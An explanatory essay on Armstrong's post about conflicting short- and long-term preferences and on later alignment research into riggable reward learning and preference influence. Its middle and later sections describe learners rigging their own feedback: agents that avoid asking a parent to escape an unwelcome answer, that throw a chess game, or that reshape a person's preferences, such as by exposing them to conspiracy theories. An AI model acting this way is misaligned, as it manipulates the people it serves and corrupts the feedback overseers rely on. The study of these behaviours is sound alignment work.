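# Stuart Armstrong's "Humans are not agents: short vs long term" and the problem of incoherent preferences

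## The person who wants to die at a hundred, but never this year

*Humans are not agents: short vs long term* is a one-page post that Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published on 9 June 2017 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Armstrong imagines a person who does not want to live past a hundred but who, every year, wants to live to the next. He asks what an AI helper should do when it is trying to give this person what they want but unavoidably influences what they end up wanting.

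The problem arises in value learning, in which an AI learns what people want instead of being given a fixed goal. Writing human values directly into a machine is very hard, as Armstrong noted in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). Having the machine learn them from programmers or other people could avoid this difficulty, but it assumes that people have definite values to learn.

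The usual formal treatment represents what a person wants as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The function is built from preferences, which are comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* roughly defines preferring A to B as taking A to be more desirable or choice-worthy than B. A utility function puts all of a person's comparisons on one scale, which is possible only if the comparisons are consistent. If someone ranks A above B and also B above A, no assignment of numbers can match both rankings.

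### The two philosophers

Armstrong sees two ways to settle the person's conflict. If the short-term wish wins, they live forever, and if the long-term wish wins, they die after a century. A commenter asked how a wish for one more year had turned into "live forever". Armstrong answered that it follows by induction, from applying the short-term wish to every day in turn, so the person never has to ask for eternity.

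An obvious move is to ask the person which wish should win, which is a question about their meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. Armstrong's example of a meta-preference is the view that long-term needs take precedence over short-term desires. He points out that this wording already favors the long-term side, because at the lowest formal level "needs" and "desires" are both just preferences. *Divergent preferences and meta-preferences*, a piece on the same problem, recommends that when two of a person's preferences diverge, the AI should use the person's meta-preferences to decide between them.

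People often have no worked-out meta-preference, and the framing of the question can sway the one they come up with. Armstrong illustrates this with a scheduling problem. Suppose we keep the person's diary and must book them a meeting with one of two philosophers. Professor R. T. Long will advise them to follow their long-term preferences, and Paul Kurtz will advise them to attend to their short-term ones. The person will argue for a while with whichever philosopher they meet first, then accept that philosopher's advice and never change their mind again, whoever they meet afterwards.

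The rules require the person to meet somebody, so we cannot stay neutral by booking no one. The first conversation also settles the matter for good, so we cannot book both philosophers and let the better argument win. We are supposed to serve the person's preferences, but our booking determines what those preferences will be. Armstrong ends by remarking that an AI which helps people while it learns their preferences will have many opportunities for this sort of shaping. He does not discuss in the post whether such an AI could use those opportunities to its own advantage.

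One commenter took the scheduling question at face value and said to book Kurtz, because that makes more efficient use of time. The answer is clear, but efficiency is the commenter's standard, and nothing in the story suggests that the person shares it.

### What Armstrong means by an agent

One commenter objected to the title because people on LessWrong use "agent" for something that rigidly pursues a single goal as though it were infinitely important. The commenter said that no such things exist or should exist, and that the word would be better used to describe humans as they are. Armstrong replied that he wrote "(idealised) agent" in the post itself for this reason, and that titles need to be punchier. He also denied that an agent's goal must be simple, saying that a utility function can be far more complex than human preferences, with no limit to the subtleties it can include.

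Another commenter accepted idealisation but did not see why it should include permanence, since textbook agents work towards goals and whether those goals change over time is a separate matter. Armstrong then defined an agent, for the post, as an expected utility maximiser with "a clear and distinct utility" that is, in practice, separate from the rest of the universe. An expected utility maximiser picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. The separation condition means that events in the world do not rewrite the utility function, so it stays stable. The person in the example meets neither condition, because they have no single ranking of lifespans and an afternoon with a philosopher is enough to give them one.

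In the same exchange Armstrong conceded that some utility function will perfectly fit every decision you make in your entire life. Such a function is easy to construct by giving the value 1 to exactly the life you in fact lead and 0 to every other. By that standard everybody is an agent, including the person who puts off death every year, so the concession seems to undercut the title. A commenter replied that they did not care about any such function. If a random glitch made them act slightly differently two years from now, their actions would match a slightly different function, and they would not mind at all.

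The commenter seems right that a function built this way has no authority over anyone. It also doesn't help with the diary, since it fits the person equally well whether they meet Long or Kurtz. (Armstrong's later work takes up the larger subject of what behaviour can and cannot reveal about preferences.) Armstrong himself wanted a utility function for its stability. An AI that serves a stable function covering human preferences has no reason to turn humans into something else so that their "preferences" become easier to satisfy.

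### Where the two wishes collide

Armstrong calls the person's state a contradiction. The post contains no mathematics, but a few lines of it are enough to test the word.

Let $n$ be the age at which the person dies and $U(n)$ the value they put on dying at that age. The yearly wish requires $U(n+1) > U(n)$ at every age. The long-term wish requires $U(100) > U(n)$ for every $n$ above 100. No function can satisfy both, because the yearly wish requires $U(101) > U(100)$ and the long-term wish requires $U(100) > U(101)$.

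The two wishes conflict directly only at this point. Take a function that rises every year up to 100, drops at 101, and then climbs again without ever regaining its height at 100. It satisfies the long-term wish completely and the yearly wish at every age but one, whereas living forever means giving up the long-term wish altogether. Dying at a hundred therefore discards far fewer of the person's comparisons. But the number of comparisons is a poor measure of how much each wish matters, and the one discarded here is the one the person will care about most on their hundredth birthday.

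All of this assumes one function for a whole life. Suppose instead that the person has a separate ranking at each age, with $U_{60}$ the ranking they hold at sixty. At sixty they want to reach sixty-one, and they would rather die at 100 than at 101. These wishes are consistent because they compare different pairs of outcomes. At a hundred, $U_{100}$ ranks dying at 101 above dying at 100. So the sixty-year-old is coherent but can foresee, forty years ahead, that they will change their mind. A commenter on the post drew this distinction between contradictory and time-inconsistent preferences. Preferences are time-inconsistent when a person will predictably come to prefer abandoning the plan they now prefer. This person's preferences are contradictory only if, at a hundred, they still hold the old wish alongside the new one, and Armstrong does not say whether they do.

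Many shifting preferences are not inconsistent in either sense. *Do I contradict myself?* gives the example of a hungry person whose desire to eat weakens after lunch. Eating at noon and eating again at two are different outcomes, and the person can hold the same view at breakfast, at noon and at two of how good each would be. In Armstrong's example, the outcomes stay the same, a death at 100 or a death at 101, but the person's ranking of them depends on when they are asked.

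The reversal can cost the person money. Suppose that at sixty they pay 1 unit for an arrangement that commits them to the plan, and at a hundred they pay 1 more to be let out of it. They live on, 2 units poorer. Had they done nothing, they would have lived on and kept the money, an outcome they would prefer at both ages. Anyone who sold them both the commitment and the release would collect the 2 units. Philosophers often treat being exploitable in this way as a sign of irrationality. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, rejects one way of discounting the distant future as irrational because others can exploit people who discount that way.

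The charge does not fully apply here. A sixty-year-old who foresees the release will not pay for the commitment, so the loss comes from failing to plan around the reversal, not from the reversal itself. The economists Rizzo and Whitman, in *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, go further and deny that predictably changing one's mind implies irrationality. On their account, people are still negotiating between conflicting desires to indulge and to hold off, and rationality does not require them to have finished at the outset. That fits Armstrong's person fairly well, since Armstrong stipulates that their meta-preference is unformed. But it does not change the helper's position, because the helper still chooses who joins the negotiation.

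### Strotz and the plan nobody keeps

Economists described this reversal long before 2017. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), Strotz imagined someone who picks the spending plan that looks best today and is free to reconsider it later. He argued that this person will generally not stick to the plan, even if everything turns out as they expected. If people discount a future pleasure according to how far off it is, the relative weights they give to two future dates change as the dates approach. This doesn't happen if they discount at a constant rate, because the passage of time then scales all the weights equally. Someone who knows they won't keep to their plan can bind themselves in advance, or choose the best plan that their later selves will actually follow.

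Armstrong built a model of this kind four months after the post. In *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* (2017), a person receives a long-term reward $R^l$ and a short-term reward $R^s$ at each turn, and at turn $t$ they care about

$$R_t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty} \left( \gamma_l^{\tau} R^l_{t+\tau} + \gamma_s^{\tau} R^s_{t+\tau} \right), \qquad 0 < \gamma_s < \gamma_l \le 1.$$

The two $\gamma$s are discount factors. The short-term reward has the smaller one, so it loses value faster with delay. Armstrong had food, sex and drugs in mind. The person plans calmly, gives in when a temptation is close, and presumably berates themselves afterwards.

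Armstrong did not apply the model to the hundred-year case, but it fits. Let $\gamma_l$ be 0.9 and $\gamma_s$ be 0.5, and let each year past a hundred add 10 units of short-term reward and take away 4 units of long-term reward. At sixty, the pleasure of a hundred-and-first year is forty turns away and weighs practically nothing, while the long-term loss still weighs about 0.06, so the person wants to stop at a hundred. On the hundredth birthday, the same year is worth 10 − 4, a gain. The year after it adds 5 − 3.6, still a gain, and the third year adds 2.5 − 3.24, a loss. The hundred-year-old would like exactly two more years. At 102 they would again like exactly two more, so if they choose year by year, they live forever. But if they were offered a single choice at a hundred between dying at once and living forever, they would choose to die, because the endless series of long-term losses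 adds up to 40 and the pleasures only to 20.

Armstrong considers several ways of making such a person consistent and finds none of them ideal. Freezing the reward as it stands today almost eliminates the short-term reward, because its share shrinks exponentially. With the numbers above, its weight relative to the long-term reward falls below a third of one per cent after ten turns. Giving both rewards the same discount factor has the opposite problem, since indulgence then takes over long-range plans. Armstrong also considers looking at how the person typically lives and designing a new reward that produces roughly the same mix of discipline and indulgence, more efficiently. This makes sense for eating chocolate, which a person can do in moderation, but it is harder to apply to dying, which is all or nothing.

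Vanessa Kosoy replied to the model that freezing preferences is correct by definition, because an agent that has to design its successor today will rationally have the successor pursue what it wants today. The argument is sound for any given day, but it doesn't determine which day's preferences to freeze. With the same numbers, freezing at sixty has the person die at 100, freezing at a hundred has them die at 102, and equalising the discount factors keeps them alive forever, since every further year then has a net benefit.

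Armstrong's case stops resembling Strotz's once the philosophers come in. Strotz's planner has settled tastes at every date, even if those tastes conflict between dates, and contends only with their own later selves. Armstrong's person hasn't decided which of their wishes should govern, and an outsider will decide for them through the diary.

### A thousand harmless steps

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a similar trap in "The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer" (1990). Someone wears a device that passes an electric current through the body. It has settings from 0 to 1,000, so finely spaced that the wearer cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. Once a week the wearer may move up one setting, never down, and receives 10,000 dollars for doing so. Each step looks worth taking. At the top the wearer is in agony and would gladly return all the money to go back to 0.

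As in Armstrong's example, a series of steps that each seem attractive leads the person somewhere they did not want to go. But the self-torturer's preferences need not change over time. On the first day they already prefer each setting to the one below it and also prefer 0 to 1,000, so their ranking is circular and no utility function can represent it. Armstrong's person does not have a circular ranking at sixty. They can also name the birthday that did the damage, while the self-torturer cannot identify any such step.

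That last difference comes from the choice of a specific age, a hundred. If the person wanted only "not to live for an absurdly long time", no single year would make their life too long, and the example would closely resemble Quinn's.

### Does anyone want this?

Several commenters doubted that people have these wishes as stated. One argued that "I don't want to live past 100" is, for most people, a false statement about what they want. Another thought it carried a hidden condition, that the speaker expects to be sick, feeble-minded and perhaps in constant low-grade pain by then. Without that condition, the preference would probably change.

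Some evidence supports the hidden condition. In *How Long Do You Want to Live?*, from Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health, Skirbekk and colleagues report a survey of adults aged 42 on average. Those with fewer positive expectations of old age were more likely to prefer dying before average life expectancy, even after the researchers controlled for overall happiness. But the survey compares different people at one time, so it cannot show whether anyone's wish would change if they reached a hundred in good health. One commenter offered anecdotal evidence against the condition, citing about ten healthy, sharp and happy eighty-year-olds who felt they had lived long enough. Another argued that someone who cites not wanting to live past a hundred as a reason to skip exercise, and then skips it, can hardly be said to secretly want to live longer.

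If the condition is there, the example no longer contains a conflict. A person who learns at a hundred that old age is pleasant, and so decides to carry on, has updated a plan in response to new information. Economists who look for time inconsistency in the field face the same ambiguity. In *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, Strack and Taubinsky (2021) study people who state a preference in advance and state it again after they may have learned something relevant. They consider preferences with a single peak, such as a favourite age at death, with ages less welcome the further they lie on either side. They prove that, for such preferences, a change of mind counts against time consistency only if the later ranking of some pair of options is always the reverse of the earlier one. Reversals that stark are rare in practice, according to the paper's published version. Armstrong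 stipulates one: the person will predictably want another year, every year, whatever they learn. So the example can be sound even though real people who fit it are hard to identify.

Another commenter objected to the stipulation that the person never wants to die this year. The commenter argued that there is some chance of wanting to die in any given year, and no reason to think this chance keeps shrinking indefinitely, so the person will eventually want to die. The arithmetic is right. If the chance is a steady 1 per cent a year, the chance of wanting to continue through five hundred consecutive years is below 1 per cent. A reply in the thread gently reminded the commenter that thought experiments exist. A fuller reply is that the objection rules out "live forever" but not the clash, which requires only one birthday on which the person wants another year after all.

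Other commenters accepted the conflict and tried to resolve it. One proposed seeking a higher-level judgment by telling the person that their view depends on which philosopher they meet, or by showing them how simulated copies of themselves respond to every possible order of meetings. The commenter admitted that this relies heavily on simulation and is far from fully general. The reply was that people often resolve tensions between their values through emotion and social factors, far more than through any principled meta-preference.

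Another commenter suggested extrapolating people's philosophical abilities instead of their preferences, and letting the improved philosophers decide what to do about the preferences. Many philosophical problems seem to have correct solutions, the commenter argued, so there is some hope that this one does. The reply was that this seems true of problems about rationality but not of problems about values. If so, better philosophers might still disagree about what should happen when the person turns a hundred, and someone would still have to decide which of them the person meets first.

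## When the learner can choose what the person will want

In *Humans are not agents*, Armstrong asks what principle should guide the scheduler, and leaves the question open. If the principle is to satisfy the person's preferences as fully as possible, whatever they turn out to be, then a scheduler that can also choose those preferences does best by choosing ones that are easy to satisfy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out when a learner has this incentive and how much it will give up to act on it.

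The agent in their paper learns a reward function, a numerical statement of what it should pursue, while acting to collect as much of that reward as possible. Designers usually keep learning and acting in separate stages. When they happen together and a human supplies the feedback, the agent can raise its reward by changing the human's answers.

### Learning a career by asking a parent

The paper's running example is a child who wants to know which career to pursue. The child asks one parent, who gives a definite answer that the child accepts permanently. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and only 1 if it is "doctor". Whether asking counts as learning depends on what the parents would say.

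Suppose the parents agree with each other and the child doesn't know what they agree on. Either parent will then reveal the same fact. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable, because facts outside the learner's control fix its result. Let $h$ be the full history of what the agent does and observes, and let $\mu$ stand for a way the world might be. A learning process is uninfluenceable if some rule $P(R \mid \mu)$ assigns reward functions $R$ to worlds so that, for every history,

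$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

The agent's actions affect only the last term, its evidence about which world it is in.

Now suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the child knows this. The child can pick a career by picking a parent. This process is riggable, meaning that its expected result depends on what the learner does. Write $\pi$ for the agent's policy, the full description of what it would do in every situation, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]$ for the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it might end up with. A process is riggable if, at some stage,

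$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R] \quad \text{for some policies } \pi, \pi',$$

and unriggable if, at every stage,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R] \quad \text{for all policies } \pi, \pi'.$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse is not true. If the child thinks all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent they ask, so choosing whom to ask cannot make either career more likely on average. But if the parents disagree, the answer depends on which parent the child asks, and no fact about the world determines which career is right.

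Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show how an agent can exploit this gap. A coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and it gets a reward if that side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the rewards without swapping the sides. The chance of getting each reward function stays at one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap anyway, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

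The paper also proves a partial converse. If the set of possible worlds is rich enough, every unriggable process has the same average results as some uninfluenceable one, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. In the chess example, this means throwing the game is also optimal under some uninfluenceable process. Such a process makes the reward depend on facts, but someone still has to choose sensible ones.

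The scheduler in the post is in the same position as the child whose parents disagree. If a death at 100 is easier to deliver than endless life, a learner rewarded for satisfying preferences will book Professor Long, whether or not long-term wishes deserve priority. If a cure for ageing were easy to provide, the same learner might book Kurtz.

Even "easier" is unclear here, because comparing 10 with 1 assumes that two different reward functions share a scale. Multiplying every doctor reward by 20 would not change how that reward function ranks outcomes, but the child would then ask the father instead.

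### Paying to get the right answer

A riggable learner will accept losses to get the answer it does best with. Suppose the parents still disagree, but asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1, whichever career the child ends up wanting. Asking the mother then yields 9 by the banker reward and 0 by the doctor reward. Asking the father yields 10 and 1, so it is better by both rewards.

The agent asks the mother because it scores each action by the reward function that action would give it. It therefore compares 9 for a child who wants to be a banker with 1 for a child who wants to be a doctor. Similarly, the scheduler would send the person to Long even if Long's office were a miserable train ride away and Kurtz lived next door.

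Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind. But for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes such a loss optimal while keeping the structure of the learning.

They also trained agents on the parents example in a grid four squares wide and three high. The father is one square to the agent's left and the mother two squares to its right. Money for the banker lies directly above the agent and a stethoscope for the doctor directly below. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each move subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. An agent that has asked nobody gives each career half weight. The researchers stipulated that the mother's answer is correct. They compared a standard agent, which adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, with a "counterfactual"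 agent, which always uses the answer the mother would give. Both learned by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, and the researchers averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Reward by its own reckoning | True reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
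| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the top row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but the banker reward doesn't count in full until it hears her answer, so it loses 0.4 by going to ask her. In the middle row, it knows that either parent would say "doctor", which would leave it little to gain, so it avoids them both. It then values the money at half of 10, less one move, although it has achieved nothing according to the correct reward function. In the bottom row, it asks the father only because he is nearer, and when the parents disagree it pursues the wrong career.

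The researchers chose the payoffs in this tiny world, so we can't infer from the numbers how often deployed systems behave like this. But ordinary trial-and-error training found these strategies without anyone suggesting them. The refusal to ask seems the most worrying one in a real assistant, because an assistant that expected an inconvenient answer could just never raise the subject.

### The default that someone has to choose

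The counterfactual agent illustrates the paper's remedy, which can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an agent told to maximise a reward written in an envelope. The agent can't affect a reward written an hour ago, but if the reward is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the note itself. The counterfactual agent is told to maximise the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still forge a note, but it learns nothing from the forgery about what that person would have written.

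To apply this generally, the designer picks a default policy $\pi_0$ and defines the correct reward function as the one the agent would have learned by following it:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h).$$

In the grid, the default was to walk straight to the mother. The agent need not follow the default, because it only has to work out what would have happened if it had.

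Whoever sets the scheduler's default is making the value judgement that the default was meant to avoid. The post rules out the natural default, which is to arrange no meeting and see what the person comes to think. If the default is Long, the long-term wish is correct by definition, and if it is Kurtz, the short-term one is. Tossing a coin gives each wish half weight, but the AI must still deliver one life or the other, so the result depends on the scale of the two reward functions, as it did for the child. There may be an answer to whom the person would have met if the AI had never existed, but treating that answer as authoritative means letting a chance meeting decide how long the person should live.

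The remedy can also leave the AI serving a wish that the person has firmly rejected, which happens if the default is Long and the person meets Kurtz. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the related difficulty that a process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to specify a great deal rigorously in advance.

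### When is a preference overridden?

Perhaps the scheduler could at least avoid manipulating the person. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) try to define manipulation in an appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They want to separate informative from manipulative advertising, and their more extreme examples include drug injections and coercive brain surgery.

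Armstrong and Mindermann's test uses regret, which is how much value a person loses, by a given reward function, compared with the best available policy. An AI's action overrides the person's reward function $R$ if it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour leads to high regret by $R$. For example, an advertisement that gets someone to buy things that do them no good by $R$ has changed their behaviour but not $R$. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this measure has "no natural zero or default". By this measure, an AI that fails to make an irrational person perfectly rational also counts as overriding them. They also say that their formalism does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

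They then show why an AI might override someone even when it is nearly sure what the person wants. Suppose it is 99 per cent confident in $R$, and leaving the person alone is worth 10. It could instead remake their behaviour to suit an alternative reward function, which has only a 1 per cent chance of being the correct one but is so easy to satisfy that it would be worth 100. The new behaviour costs the person little by the original standard, which falls from 10 to 9.5. The expected value of overriding is

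$$0.01 \times 100 + 0.99 \times 9.5 \approx 10.4,$$

which beats 10. With these odds, any alternative worth more than 59.5 would be enough. And the AI may search through all the alternatives for the one that pays best, so a low probability for each is weak protection. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager.

If the person is less than fully rational, the AI gains from taking over even when it is certain of $R$, because it can make the person pursue $R$ more effectively. Whether this is help or usurpation depends on factors the formalism leaves out.

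The test also requires a reward function to measure regret against. Booking either Long or Kurtz overrides the person by the other's standard. The person has not yet adopted either standard, so the test can't settle the scheduler's problem.

### Eight ways to serve a changing person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, start from the changing person instead of the learner. In the standard model of sequential decisions, an agent moves between states and collects reward. They add the person's "cognitive state" $\theta$, which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as beliefs and moods. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the AI's actions can change both the world and $\theta$. They call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best by every reward function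 the person could come to have.

In their main example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially values exposure at −100, but the first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further one at 100. If the AI adds up the values Bob assigns at each step, the total is positive by the third step. They also prove a more general result for a person with two possible reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the changed person can get a higher average reward than the unchanged one ever could, an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Shortening the planning horizon doesn't reliably prevent such influence, because some kinds, such as clickbait, produce reward immediately.

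Carroll and colleagues compared eight notions of what it would mean to serve such a person well.

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The AI gains by making them easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation pays if the final self approves |
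| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in early views, or make the person miserable later |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves they would have become without the AI | It gives up on improving on that course and can still reward bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the AI leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
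| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring the future | Some influence pays immediately, and the AI becomes less capable |
| Privileged reward | One reward function, taken to be correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every self they could become, all of whom must find the AI at least as good as inaction | Inaction may be the only policy that passes |

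The initial-reward notion can lead an AI to act against what a person later wants, though it looks safest because an AI that ignores later preferences seems to have no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, and he finds he dislikes the life. The AI keeps encouraging him because it serves the preferences he had before he tried it.

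Three of the eight notions (natural shifts, constrained real-time and ParetoUD) compare the AI's conduct with doing nothing, an option the post removes. Initial reward gives little guidance, because the person has not ranked the two wishes at the start. Under final reward, the scheduler would choose whichever philosopher produces the more easily satisfied person. Privileged reward would work only after someone had decided whether Long or Kurtz was right.

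Carroll and colleagues assumed throughout that the AI knows every reward function and how each action changes it, so better knowledge of people would not remove the difficulty. They also found that the mathematics alone may not be enough to identify bad influence. If Bob's story is retold with a different subject but the same numbers, the influence can look welcome. Their model's reward functions cannot directly evaluate a change from one reward function to another, so the model can express meta-preferences only indirectly. This limitation matters particularly for Armstrong's case. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

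Later work has taken up the model. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to whole populations. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that inaction always passes the ParetoUD test, so in practice following the test would often mean doing nothing. They accept that AI will influence preferences and propose limits on how it does so. They call these limits meta-preferences, though designers choose them and the user need not want them. Under these limits, an AI should avoid worsening conflict between a person's layers of preference or making their factual beliefs less accurate. It should also limit how much and how fast it changes their preferences, and leave them endorsing the outcome. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

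Most of these limits give no reason to choose one philosopher over the other. Both end the conflict between the person's wishes, and since the person never reconsiders, they will endorse either result. Neither philosopher has to say anything false. The bound on induced change requires a baseline, which Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave open, suggesting minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. Keeping options open does seem to favour Kurtz, because a person who stays alive can still choose to die later. But Armstrong stipulates that the person will never change their mind, so they would never use that option.

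### How much can an AI change now?

Armstrong's philosophers succeed every time, in one conversation, and permanently. Present AI systems fall far short of that, but they already persuade better than skilled people do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared them with opponents including world-championship debaters and professional canvassers, over 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, and raised nearly three times as much in real donations to Save the Children as the canvassers. Their advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster, since coached experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length. In the voice conversations studied in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people's opinions also moved when the model had no instruction to persuade.

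Persuasion appears much weaker outside such set-piece conversations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of comparable persuasion in everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their attitudes shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

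The scheduler in the post can do that, since the person has to argue with one philosopher or the other, so the larger figure is the closer comparison. But the experiment measured opinions about a policy, and people's preferences about which of their own wishes should take priority may be easier to change. In the psychological research that Kanwal and Tran review, making a choice changes people's preferences most often when those preferences were already weak or uncertain, and many people have never considered whether their sixty-year-old self should overrule their hundred-year-old one.

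## Why behaviour does not show what a person wants

In the post, Armstrong tells readers what the person wants. A real helper would have to find out, mostly by watching what the person does. Even if the person's wishes did not conflict, the helper could not infer them from behaviour without assuming something about how well the person pursues them.

Armstrong made this second argument later in 2017, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, and worked it out mathematically with Sören Mindermann in their paper on Occam's razor. The argument concerns inverse reinforcement learning, inferring a reward function from observed behaviour.

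### A machine with three buttons

Armstrong begins with a machine called H, which can press either of two buttons. Its entire program is to keep pressing the first button, switch buttons each time somebody outside presses a third button, X, and shut off after a large number of turns.

Everything H will ever do is consistent with three different accounts of what it wants. H may want to press the first button, in which case X acts on it like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, in which case X frees it from annoying social obligations. Or X may change which button gives H pleasure, in which case H does what it wants the whole time.

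One commenter replied that H doesn't want anything, just as a retractable pen doesn't want to leave marks on paper. The commenter thought it makes sense to talk about rewards only for things that predict the consequences of their actions and pick the best, as a chess program does. That seems right about H, but Armstrong pointed out in the same thread that a chess program's behaviour doesn't show what it wants either. A program that tends to keep its bishops may want to keep them, or it may want to win and have a bug that makes it overvalue them. He added that many unexamined human values are much like H, because they are influenced by things that may or may not be relevant.

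### Every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into two parts. The reward function $R$ contains everything the person is after. The planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. A planner and a reward function form a compatible pair if together they produce the person's actual policy $\pi$:

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

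In this set-up, the observer already knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so it cannot learn anything more by watching.

Their first theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives.

Suppose the person in the post chooses to continue at 99, at 100 and at 101. At least four pairs fit.

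| Planner | Reward function | What an AI serving that reward function would do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Values every further year of life | Keep them alive indefinitely |
| Short-sighted, swayed by the pleasures of the coming year | Values a life that ends at 100 | Help them stop at 100 |
| Anti-rational, always picks the worst option | Hates being alive | End their life at once |
| Indifferent, continues whatever the reward function is | Values nothing | Anything, since all outcomes score the same |

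Asking the person doesn't solve this problem, because speaking is behaviour too. If they say at sixty that they want to die at a hundred, someone who assumes a rational planner can still explain the statement as an attempt to sound philosophical.

Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves rewards partly ambiguous. Watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments can settle much of this ambiguity, though not the scale of the rewards. But more environments don't necessarily help when the person's rationality is also unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as a case of Hume's point that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is" without some further premise.

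How much could an AI lose by guessing? Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy $\pi$ the AI follows, some reward function gives it at least half the worst regret possible:

$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

For the reward function with the widest gap in value between its best and worst policies, an AI policy in the lower half of that gap loses at least half the gap. A policy in the upper half loses at least half the gap by the negative of that reward function, which reverses the ranking. Hedging cannot guarantee a smaller loss. An AI that tosses a coin on the person's hundredth birthday loses, on average, half of what is at stake, whichever wish was the real one.

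One reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's submission thought that carrying this bound over from the earlier work took little effort and that the paper's main contribution was its treatment of simplicity.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. The standard formal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the theory. Choosing the simplest theory can rule out silly accounts of a person only if a sensible account is simpler.

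Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs to show otherwise:

- The indifferent planner, which always outputs $\pi$, goes with a reward of zero for everything.
- A greedy planner, which takes whatever action pays most right now, goes with a reward function that pays 1 for doing what $\pi$ prescribes and 0 for anything else.
- An anti-greedy planner, which takes whatever pays least, goes with the negative of that reward function.

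All three are only a few lines of code longer than the policy itself. The policy in turn cannot be much more complex than any compatible pair, because applying the planner to the reward function produces it. Writing $K$ for complexity, every compatible pair $(p, R)$ therefore satisfies

$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \leq K(p, R) + c,$$

where $c$ is a small constant.

For any pair $(p, R)$, define $-p$ as the planner that does with $R$ what $p$ does with $-R$. Then $(-p, -R)$ produces the same policy as $(p, R)$, because the two minus signs cancel. So for any accurate account of a person, however subtle, there is another of about the same length that matches the same behaviour, but in which the person wants the exact opposite and always fails to get it.

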